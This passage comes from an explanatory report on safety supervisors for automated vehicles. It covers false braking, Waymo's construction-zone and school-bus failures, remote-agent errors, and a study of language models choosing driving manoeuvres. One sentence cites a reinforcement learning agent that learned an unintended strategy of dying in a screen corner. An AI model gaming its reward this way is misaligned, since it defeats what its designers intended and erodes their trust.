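A modest overlap has removed about nine-tenths of the benefit. Engineers therefore try to combine sensors that work on different principles, such as radar and cameras, and avoid processing their data with the same software. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken lens, but not against glare.

### Braking for nothing

Real emergencies are so rare that even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets one emergency every 100,000 miles and its supervisor checks the road ten times a second. At an average of 30 mph, that is 120 million checks for each emergency. If one check in ten million wrongly finds an obstacle, the car will brake unnecessarily 12 times for every real emergency.

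Designers can require several checks in a row to agree before the car brakes, but this takes time. If the supervisor in the running example waits half a second at 37.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 11 metres per second. Uber's engineers made a similar tradeoff when they suppressed braking for one second. Waiting may also help less than designers hope, because a shadow that resembles an obstacle in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

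NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars. Tesla and the regulator had received 25,900 separate reports, about one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and investigators found no crashes.

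These reports concern cruise control and Tesla's driving automation, not emergency braking, so the fault was in the nominal controller. They still show how sensing affects false alarms, because some of the data coincided with Tesla's move in 2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

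False emergency braking in lorries seems to have done more harm. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler lorries and 347 reports that may relate to the problem. Of those reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The reports don't give a reliable crash rate, since drivers are more likely to report false braking that ends in a crash. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the lorry by only 5 mph.

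Some of the lorries had a different supplier's braking system, which produced significantly fewer claims on the same models and model years. Better design could therefore probably prevent some false alarms. To know whether the system with fewer claims was also safer, investigators would need to compare how often each system failed to brake for a real obstacle.

False alarms are also difficult to reproduce. In another investigation, NHTSA recorded that Volkswagen knew of 226 reports of possible false emergency braking in its Atlas. Many customers said dealers could not reproduce the problem, while Volkswagen suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits.

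### A two-second rule

A crude model can cause so many false alarms that the supervisor makes driving worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, tested driving software on 16 routes in a simulator, with and without a supervisor that braked fully whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at the current speeds. The supervisor cut the average driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 32.5 to 22.0. Cars kept stopping and restarting until they ran out of time. Their infraction score was also worse, so the extra braking did not improve safety.

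A comparison with the running example suggests one reason. Under the two-second rule, the car starts braking for a stationary obstacle at a distance proportional to its speed, but its stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed.

| Speed | Two-second rule brakes at | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 37.3 m |
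| 30 m/s | 60 m | 81.0 m |

The rule is about right at 20 metres per second, but far too cautious in slow traffic and dangerously late on a motorway. Making it longer or shorter would fix one problem and worsen the other. A supervisor that calculates the stopping distance avoids both problems, as long as it has the right value for braking.

### Why people switch supervisors off

Drivers may decide that a supervisor causes more danger than it prevents. In *NHTSA Complaint #11687450*, reproduced by VehicleFlaws, the owner of a 2025 Tesla Model Y describes switching off emergency braking because they feared a false activation could cause a rear-end collision. The system turns back on for the next drive, and the owner wants Tesla to let it stay off. One complaint does not show how common this is, but the F-16 pilots reacted the same way to the prospect of a single unnecessary pull-up.

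Designers therefore need to account for drivers who will switch the system off. Suppose a sensitive supervisor prevents 50% of crashes when it is on, but 20% of drivers disable it. It then prevents 40% of crashes across the fleet. A less sensitive version that prevents 45% when it is on, and annoys only 2% of drivers enough that they disable it, would prevent about 44% across the fleet, despite performing worse on a test track.

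Designers could instead remove the off switch, but that is risky if the supervisor can be wrong. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did so because they could switch off the system that was moving the tail.

### When no safe command is left

A supervisor may detect a danger and still find no command that avoids it. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened in a simulation of a three-lane motorway with 18 other vehicles. The main controller planned a route to suit the passenger's preference for speed and tendency to motion sickness. A separate supervisor checked whether the plan would keep the car on the road and away from other vehicles for the next 1.5 seconds. If the plan failed this check, the supervisor searched a fixed list of steering and acceleration commands for a safe one.

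No car crashed in 2,304 training runs or 1,188 evaluation runs. The supervisor intervened on 1.6% of training steps, or about 9,000 times. On 34 of those steps, and on 15 evaluation steps, it predicted that every command on its list would lead to a violation.

One likely reason is that the supervisor did not require its plans to end in a safe state. Its 1.5-second plans were also too short to include a full stop, which takes four seconds at maximum braking from the car's starting speed of 16 metres per second. The supervisor also relied on predictions of what other drivers would do, which is why Mo and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee.

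When no command was safe, the supervisor chose the one that delayed the predicted violation the longest. This gives other drivers time to react, but it does not necessarily reduce the harm. Suppose braking would lead to a collision in 1.2 seconds at 5 metres per second, while swerving would lead to one in 1.4 seconds at 10 metres per second. The supervisor would swerve, although the crash would have four times the kinetic energy.

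The car also exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps. The supervisor intervened on 16 of these. On the other 90, the main controller failed to find a plan and used a simple fallback that did not enforce the limits. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit of 2.2 m/s² and more than most road cars' tyres can provide. The simulation allowed this because it did not limit the car's grip. A real car would probably have slid, so we can't be sure that every escape in the simulation would have worked on a road.

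Mo and colleagues recommend applying the same motion limits to the fallback and the supervisor before trying the system in a real car. These limits would prevent impossible manoeuvres, but they would also leave the supervisor with fewer commands to choose from, so it might more often have no safe one.

### A supervisor that never stepped in

Li and colleagues also tested a supervisor with two rules for the driving software. Before a junction, the planned path had to bend in the direction of the instructed turn. If the software applied the throttle, the car had to start moving within about 1.5 seconds. If the software broke either rule, a simpler controller took over for at least a second.

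Neither rule was triggered in 96 runs, even though the cars completed less than half of each route on average and committed many infractions. The software was failing in ways that the rules did not describe.

The supervisor still affected the driving because it also always limited steering to 80% of the maximum and throttle to 90%. With the ordinary driving software, the average score rose from 32.5 to 33.2, which is well within the uncertainty of the test. Any benefit must have come from these fixed limits, since the rules did nothing.

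The limits seemed to do harm when the researchers improved the driving software by giving it clearer descriptions of nearby hazards. The score fell from 40.5 without the supervisor to 35.7 with it, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Li and colleagues think the better-informed software tried to steer sharply around hazards and the supervisor cut those manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but they reached the explanation by elimination and did not repeat the test without the limits. If the explanation is right, limits that were harmless with cautious software became dangerous when the software improved. A company that updates its driving software would then need to retest it with the supervisor, even if the supervisor has not changed.

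### Harms that nobody wrote down

A supervisor protects only against the harms its designers included. Mo and colleagues' supervisor checked whether the car would collide or leave the road, but not how hard its own commands would throw a passenger sideways. A stopping-distance supervisor likewise treats full braking as completely safe as long as the car stops in time, even if a passenger is standing.

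Designers can add the missing harms to the model, but each addition limits how the supervisor can respond. If a shuttle bus should never brake harder than 4 m/s² because passengers may be standing, it needs 54 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 37.3. If a child steps out 45 metres ahead, the supervisor cannot protect both the child and the passengers. Designers then need to rank the harms, so that the bus exceeds its braking limit to avoid hitting someone.

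Tests do not necessarily reveal a harm that the designers overlooked, because a test usually measures the same harms that they wrote down.

### A proof about the model is not a proof about the road

The guarantee for the stopped-vehicle example assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². That assumption is false on the slippery road, so the proof is still valid but does not apply there.

The proof makes the remaining risk easier to examine. If its logic is correct, a collision of the kind it covers can happen only when at least one assumption fails. Suppose the proof has five assumptions and each fails on one trip in 10,000. The proof then doesn't apply on at most one trip in 2,000. Most of those trips involve no emergency, so not all of them would end in a crash.

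Engineers have to estimate those failure rates from evidence about the world. To be 95% confident that an assumption fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trips without a failure. Those trips would also have to resemble the ones the car will make, because summer trips provide almost no evidence about braking on ice.

The supervisor can also check some assumptions while the car is moving. It can compare its sensors with each other, and the position it predicted a moment ago with the one it measures. If they disagree, it can slow the car or increase its margins before an emergency develops. These checks work best for faults that appear in ordinary driving, such as a drifting sensor. They are much less useful for weak brakes or a lack of grip, which may show up only when the car needs to stop.

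## What does human judgement add that a model-based supervisor lacks?

A model-based supervisor checks only for dangers that its designers described. People are supposed to handle the rest, and they may contribute in at least six ways: recognising what an unfamiliar scene means, reading gestures and intentions, knowing when to break a rule, weighing harms that nobody specified, getting a stopped machine moving again, and taking responsibility for the outcome. For each, we need to know whether people do it well and whether software could do it too.

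Accident reports are a poor guide to what human judgement adds, because they leave out the accidents that people prevented. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to correct this for airline pilots in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They used an earlier finding, that crews deal with an equipment malfunction on about one flight in five, to calculate that pilots had managed malfunctions about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

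That ratio exaggerates the pilots' contribution, since most malfunctions would not have caused an accident and software could have handled some of the others. But it is useful because the common claim that people cause most accidents leaves out the accidents they prevent. On the road, the drivers who avoided the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia are on record only because a Ford then crashed at each site. Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for robotaxis, because the companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

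### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, without hitting anyone or anything. Six days later, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

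Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Its cars entered freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times in April, and seven cars drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. According to the recall notice that followed, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and gradually restored freeway rides from late July, about three months before the cars drove into the closure at Burlingame.

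A car can detect every cone and still drive into a closed lane. A supervisor that checks only for collisions treats each cone as a small obstacle, and the gap between two cones is wide enough to drive through. The closed lane beyond may be the emptiest part of the road, so it would pass every test in the stopped-vehicle example. A driver has to understand that the line of cones closes the whole area behind it, including the empty parts.

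Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Slowing down was too weak a response because the water could make the car lose control.

People drive into floods and closed lanes too, so they are not reliable at this kind of recognition, and it is not impossible for software. One difference is that robotaxis run the same software, so a layout that confuses one car will probably confuse the others. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well get it right. That would explain why three cars entered the closure at Burlingame, and why the Phoenix cars made the same kind of mistake five times in one day. A software fix also reaches every car, but it only helps if engineers have understood the fault. In the meantime, Waymo is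 testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Reading gestures and intentions

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, slowing or holding back the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. A slow patrol car is something to overtake when judged only by its position and speed, but a driver who understands the traffic break knows to stay behind it.

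Engineers can train software to recognise a patrol car or a raised hand. It is harder to train it to judge who has authority, such as whether the person waving a driver through a red light is a police officer or a passer-by. People judge this from clothing, position and what else is happening. Software could learn those cues too, but it would have few examples of the rarer situations. People also make mistakes, and an impostor in a high-visibility jacket could probably fool many of them.

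Driving software already predicts other people's intentions, because it could not merge or cross a junction otherwise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a case where such a prediction went wrong. Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

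Most people know that a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so they would not expect it to pull away. The software could detect the bus and had a rule about stopping for it, but its prediction gave too little weight to why the bus was there.

### Knowing when to break a rule

The school bus fault was also a bad decision about which of two rules to break. Driverless cars have to make such decisions, because a car that never crossed a solid line could wait behind a broken-down lorry for hours. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way.

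Software needs someone to rank the rules in advance, or at least to give it suitable examples. A person can sometimes work from the purpose of a rule instead. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines after hitting birds over New York in January 2009, the crew turned to a checklist written for engine failure at cruising altitude. They had only a few minutes and could not finish it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started a small generator in the tail almost at once, well before the checklist called for it. Federal investigators concluded that this improved the outcome because it kept electrical power on and preserved the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. All 155 people on board survived the landing on the Hudson River.

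Designers could have put that step first, and a computer would then have done it faster. The captain's contribution was to see that the order was wrong for a situation the checklist's designers had not planned for. Reinforcement learning systems can also find solutions nobody planned, but the Road Runner agent that learned to die in the corner of the screen shows why a company might not want a car to experiment with its rules.

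People also break rules for bad reasons, such as impatience. A machine that lets people override it cannot easily distinguish an override by a captain who understands the purpose of a checklist from one by a driver who is late for work.

### Weighing harms that nobody specified

When California barred Waymo from freeways, the DMV called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo had a strong overall safety record at the time. According to Sataua, the company reports that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

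Both assessments can be right, because a robotaxi can be much safer on an average mile and still expose roadworkers to a danger that ordinary drivers rarely create. The roadworkers also don't benefit from the ride. Their risk would show up in the crash rate only after a car had hit someone, so the DMV acted on a harm that the company's main statistics did not measure.

Those statistics also describe older software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes to the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The school bus fault supports this view, because it first appeared in a software release for cars that already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses.

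People are needed to decide what counts as a serious failure. Once officials decide that entering a closure does, software can count such entries and engineers can design against them. The DMV's officials made that decision days after the event, from an office. The need for such decisions is a good reason to have people oversee a fleet, but it doesn't require anyone to watch each car as it drives.

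### Getting a stopped machine moving again

During a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. California drivers must treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, so the rule is easy to program. But the cars also sent a surge of requests to remote staff.

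Every other car in the jam had its own driver, who could look at a dark junction and decide when to go, while Waymo's cars shared a small pool of remote staff. Either more staff or software that needed to ask them less often would have helped, so the jam doesn't show that the cars needed more human judgement.

Remote staff are more useful when a single car stops for an unusual reason. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. NTSB investigators say a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Calling for help is simple to automate, and since 2018 the European Union has required new car models to call automatically after a serious crash. Moving the car is riskier, because somebody has to be sure that no one is lying in front of or under it.

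### A wrong answer in Austin

The case of the Austin school bus, introduced earlier, is the clearest evidence that a human supervisor can make a machine less safe. Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, the bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, a four-lane road with no central barrier. It was daylight and the road was dry. The bus had red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next:

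1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The Waymo car sent its question about the signals to remote staff.
4. Another car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, but this count doesn't fairly compare people with robotaxis because it leaves out anyone who stopped and stayed stopped. Still, if the Waymo car had been unable to request human help and had waited, it would have obeyed the law.

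The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". A poorly timed image could have contributed, since strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, but this is speculation. The agency is still investigating and has not named a probable cause. It confirmed that it was adding a March 25 incident to the same investigation (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Phil Koopman, a long-standing researcher on self-driving safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028 (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

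How the car used the answer matters as much as the answer itself. Suppose its own sensors had suggested a 90% chance that the signals were active, and suppose agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the signals were active despite the "No":

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A car that treated the agent's answer as final would have a one-in-three chance of driving past children getting on a bus. Waiting would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. A human answer is useful evidence, but it should be very strong before a car leaves a safe position because of it.

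The agent's mistake was also separate from the software fault behind the recall. Waymo had finished installing its fix by November 17, 2025, about eight weeks before the mistake. The fix did not end the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025 (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

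Experts disagree on whether people do better. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses each group encounters, as well as how many it passes.

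### Can a language model do this job?

The Austin agent had to look at a scene and answer a question about it in words. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can now attempt the same task. *AutoAgent0* (2026), an October paper from researchers at four American universities, tested such a model as part of a supervisor for driving software. The supervisor works in three stages:

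1. **Correct the picture of the scene.** A separate detector looks for objects that the driving software missed. Where its detections disagree with laser measurements, the system can ask the language model whether an object is really there.
2. **Check the plan.** Fixed rules give each proposed path a score. If one passes, the car follows the best of them.
3. **Find another way.** If every path fails, the language model chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing, or borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software turns the choice into exact paths, which have to pass the same rules. If they fail, the model receives the reasons and tries again, up to three attempts in all. After that, the car brakes.

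The language model therefore suggests a manoeuvre but never controls the car directly. The score that decides whether a path is acceptable is:

score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

N is zero if the car would soon hit something, D is zero if the path ends off the road, and P is zero if the path brings the car too close to a pedestrian. A path fails if any of these is zero. The other terms, which range from 0 to 1, reward leaving enough time to avoid a collision (T), making progress (E) and staying near the centre of a lane (L). A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass.

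This formula explicitly weighs different harms, and some of its consequences are debatable. A path that comes too close to another car, so that T is zero, can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. The same path near a pedestrian would fail. The score also has no term for passenger comfort. In a second set of tests on NavSafe-∞, a more realistic-looking simulator, the supervisor raised one driving model's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the model's comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

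### Results on unfamiliar routes

The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same start and finish, but one also contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing or a wall painted to look like a road. A run succeeds if the car finishes in time without a collision or traffic violation, though a few minor infractions are allowed. The researchers added the supervisor to three existing driving models without retraining them.

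| Driving model | Ordinary routes: alone | With supervisor | Unfamiliar routes: alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

The supervisor helped most on unfamiliar routes, which is where people are supposed to be most useful. To find out how much of this came from the language model's choices, we can look at what happened as the researchers added each part to SparseDriveV2:

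| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rules that reject bad paths, then brake | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected picture of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With manoeuvres chosen by the language model | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented nearly four-fifths of collisions, but fewer cars finished because they often stopped and had no way to continue. Letting the language model choose manoeuvres got many of them moving again but led to almost three times as many collisions as braking alone. Replacing the model's choices with random ones lowered the success rate to 73%, slightly below braking alone. The model's choices raised it to 77%, and it reached 83.4% only when the model also received feedback on why its earlier proposals had failed.

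The last row of the table suggests that poor detection still causes many of the failures. A person watching through the same cameras might see more, but nobody tested a human supervisor on these routes, so we don't know whether the language model performs as well as one.

### Against rule-based and predictive supervisors

*AutoAgent0* also compares its supervisor with six others on 160 of the routes, with each supervisor added to SparseDriveV2. The driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions.

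| Supervisor | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Predictive control of speed | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Predictive control of speed and steering | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Braking when the driving model is uncertain | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP: a language model chooses where to stop | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 61.3% | 62.6 |
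| AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

All six alternatives made the car less likely to finish successfully than it was with no supervisor. In one example, a predictive supervisor braked for a hazard and kept the car stopped until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 detected that the car was stuck and found a way around on the left.

The comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, though. A car that stops safely and never moves again fails the test, which penalizes a supervisor designed only to prevent crashes. The alternatives could also replace the driving model's plan only if their own plan scored higher under AutoAgent0's formula. When animals crossed the road in one run, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety called for braking, but its plan scored lower than the original and the car kept going. If it could have overridden the driving model regardless of score, the car would have braked. The researchers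 ran each route only once for this comparison and do not give collision rates, so it is poor evidence about which supervisor is safest. It better supports the conclusion that a supervisor needs some way to continue after stopping.

### Too slow for an emergency

The language models took seconds to respond. In a separate test with 20 saved scenes, the median response time was 4.4 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 for Anthropic's Opus 5, which the main tests used, and 8.9 for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 94 metres in 4.7 seconds.

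The simulator paused whenever the supervisor was waiting for one of these manoeuvre choices, so traffic did not move. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore do not show that the system could protect a real car during the delay. In 12 closely timed runs, the language model answered 60 such requests, an average of five per route. At about four seconds each, they would have added about 20 seconds of waiting to a typical route.

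The driving model was also slow, usually taking about 0.4 seconds to plan a path, while the simulated car updated its controls every 0.05 seconds. Faster computers would reduce this delay, but a language model that takes four seconds to respond is too slow to replace an emergency brake.

A language model could be fast enough to replace a remote assistant. Waymo's agents also take seconds to answer, and their cars must stay safe while they wait. A company can also run many copies of the model during a power cut, but the copies would share the same weaknesses, so a scene that misled one could mislead all of them, much as the construction closures did.

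The quality of the answers also varied. When a vehicle blocked the road in one test, Qwen kept changing manoeuvres but repeatedly misjudged how the vehicle was moving, and its run ended with a collision and a timeout. Opus 5 first tried to pass on the right, then reversed to make room and tried again successfully. GPT-6 Astra also misread the scene, but it waited at a distance, identified its mistake and went round. Waiting gave it a chance to correct itself, which the Austin agent did not have once the car had moved off.

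### When no recovery works

In some cases, AutoAgent0 prevented a collision but the car then stopped permanently, because none of AutoAgent0's manoeuvres passed the rules. This happened often on routes where the car needed to steer around something unfamiliar in a tight space. The supervisor raised the success rate on those routes by 18 percentage points, but the rate was still the lowest among the four groups of scenarios.

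In a test of all 200 routes using Qwen, 21 runs reached the three-minute limit with the supervisor, compared with 19 without it. The supervisor made the driving safer but did not reduce the number of cars that got stuck. The better language models may leave fewer cars stuck, but the paper does not report this count for them.

Stricter rules made cars get stuck more often. On a sample of 34 routes, the standard pass mark of 0.43 led to two collisions and two timeouts. Raising it to 0.84 eliminated the collisions, but the cars ran out of time on 12 routes. A person can get a car out of some of these situations because they are not limited to 15 manoeuvres. They can move a fallen branch, ask another driver to back up, or decide that driving over a kerb at walking pace is acceptable.

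### Who answers for the outcome?

Being accountable for the outcome is the one contribution that only people and their institutions can make, in the sense that software cannot lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison. But the person held accountable does not have to be, and often should not be, the one who was monitoring the system.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can be blamed for the failures of technology they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in a similar way the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. The nearest human operator is easy to blame because the operator's mistake is visible, while the design decisions behind it are spread across many people and years.

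In the Austin case, this happened two days after the NTSB released its preliminary account, when a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The NTSB had not determined that. The agent gave a wrong answer, but someone else decided to ask for a yes or no, chose what the agent would see, and designed the car to drive on after a single "No".

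The Tempe crash fits the idea less neatly. The car's operator had been watching television and could have braked, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber's decisions mattered too. The company had removed the second person from the car, rarely checked the camera recordings and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Only the operator was prosecuted, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

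Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers, offer a way to judge such cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They developed it partly in response to debates about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to keep a human in control but disagreed about what that meant. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
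- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A person with a finger on a button can fail to meet either condition. The button is useless if the person cannot understand the situation in time, and a machine with no button may still meet both conditions. Having someone in the loop is therefore different from having someone in control, though people often treat them as the same.

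By this standard, Waymo's software failed the tracking condition around school buses. Cars should stop because a child may step into the road, but Waymo's cars gave priority to not blocking other vehicles. Tracing is fairly easy even with nobody in the car, because from October 2025 onwards identifiable people knew what the cars were doing and could stop them. NHTSA's recall report shows that Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month, an internal safety committee approved a fix on October 30, and a separate safety board decided on a recall on December 2.

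They also had to decide whether the cars should keep driving in the meantime. According to Koopman, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused. The 12 citations that Waymo received that autumn all pointed to one fault and one company, so it was clearer who was responsible than it would have been with human drivers. With ordinary cars, police would have treated the citations as mistakes by 12 different drivers.

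Koopman argues that a person who broke school bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators had imposed no visible penalty on Waymo. He suggests a points system that would force a company to stop driving in certain conditions after repeated violations. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving had much the same effect ten months later. Waymo must show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The consequence therefore falls on the company that can fix the fault.

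Regulators can do this only if they find out what the cars have done. Koopman notes that most of the school bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, reports depended on someone happening to see a robotaxi drive by.

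## How can human and automated supervisors be combined?

Human and automated supervisors fail in different ways, so designers often use both. The designers then have to decide which supervisor acts first and which prevails when the two disagree. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Who acts first? | Who can overrule whom? | What happens when they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded control | Whoever has control at the time | The person can take control back, and an emergency system can seize it | One side's command counts and the other's has no effect |
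| Shared control | Both, continuously | Usually whoever pushes harder | The vehicle follows the combined result |
| Division by time | The machine for imminent collisions, the person for route and meaning | The machine can refuse an order that it predicts will cause a collision | The vehicle usually waits |
| Help on request | The machine, until it asks | The person, after the machine asks | If the machine notices no problem, the person never learns of one |

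Many vehicles combine these arrangements. In a hands-free car, the driver and the automation take turns steering, while emergency braking guards against a collision whichever is steering.

### Taking turns or steering together

A human and an automated supervisor can trade control by taking turns, or share it by acting at the same time. The best-studied form of shared control in cars is haptic shared control, in which the driver holds the steering wheel while a motor adds force towards the software's planned path. The driver can follow the force or resist it, and resisting does not switch the system off.

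In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink write up a debate they had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink argues for shared control whenever the driver remains responsible for the car's mistakes. Drivers who feel the automation's steering through their hands should notice sooner when it goes wrong, and they are already steering when it does. In a simulator experiment from 2008, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road.

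The Swedish test-track experiments offer some support for this, because keeping hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes but having to steer apparently did. If Abbink is right, the benefit comes from taking part in the steering.

De Winter replies that shared steering improves ordinary driving very little. In one simulator study, drivers stayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also used the help to drive faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. And if the software starts to overtake while the driver is trying to stay in lane, the two will push the wheel in opposite directions.

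His best evidence comes from another simulator study, in which automated steering swerved around a pedestrian in an emergency. In some trials, the researchers made it swerve into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and dangerously in the other 1%. There would be 10 with the automation in full control, 55 if it shared control with the driver and applied a strong force to the wheel, and 228 if it applied a weak force, because drivers would spoil many more good swerves than they would correct bad ones.

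The estimate leaves out a third kind of failure, in which the automation does nothing. The same study tested this, and full automation led to more collisions than sharing did. The car that fails to recognise a stopped vehicle ahead fails in this way, so the 10-to-55 comparison is of little use for judging that case. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the automation more often makes a wrong move or misses the danger completely.

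Petermeijer proposes choosing between trading and sharing control according to how much notice the driver will get. Trading suits simple surroundings where the car can give long notice, such as a motorway traffic jam at up to 60 km/h, with the car asking the driver to take over ten seconds ahead. Sharing suits places where the automation may reach its limits suddenly. In a test-track comparison, the car steered too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers who traded control had to take over completely, while those who shared it could correct the path but had to push against the motor. The drivers preferred sharing. De Winter and colleagues present the relationship between complexity and performance as a hypothesis, and few experiments have compared trading and sharing using the same automation.

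### How people react to being overridden

One experiment comes close to such a comparison, although it tested a machine supervising people. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit, some with help from one of two safety filters. Both filters used the same learned estimate of the car's safety margin, V, and could override the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

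The last-moment filter left the driver alone until V reached zero, then replaced the driver's commands completely. The smooth filter checked 30 times a second whether the driver's command would use up too much of the margin. It required:

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

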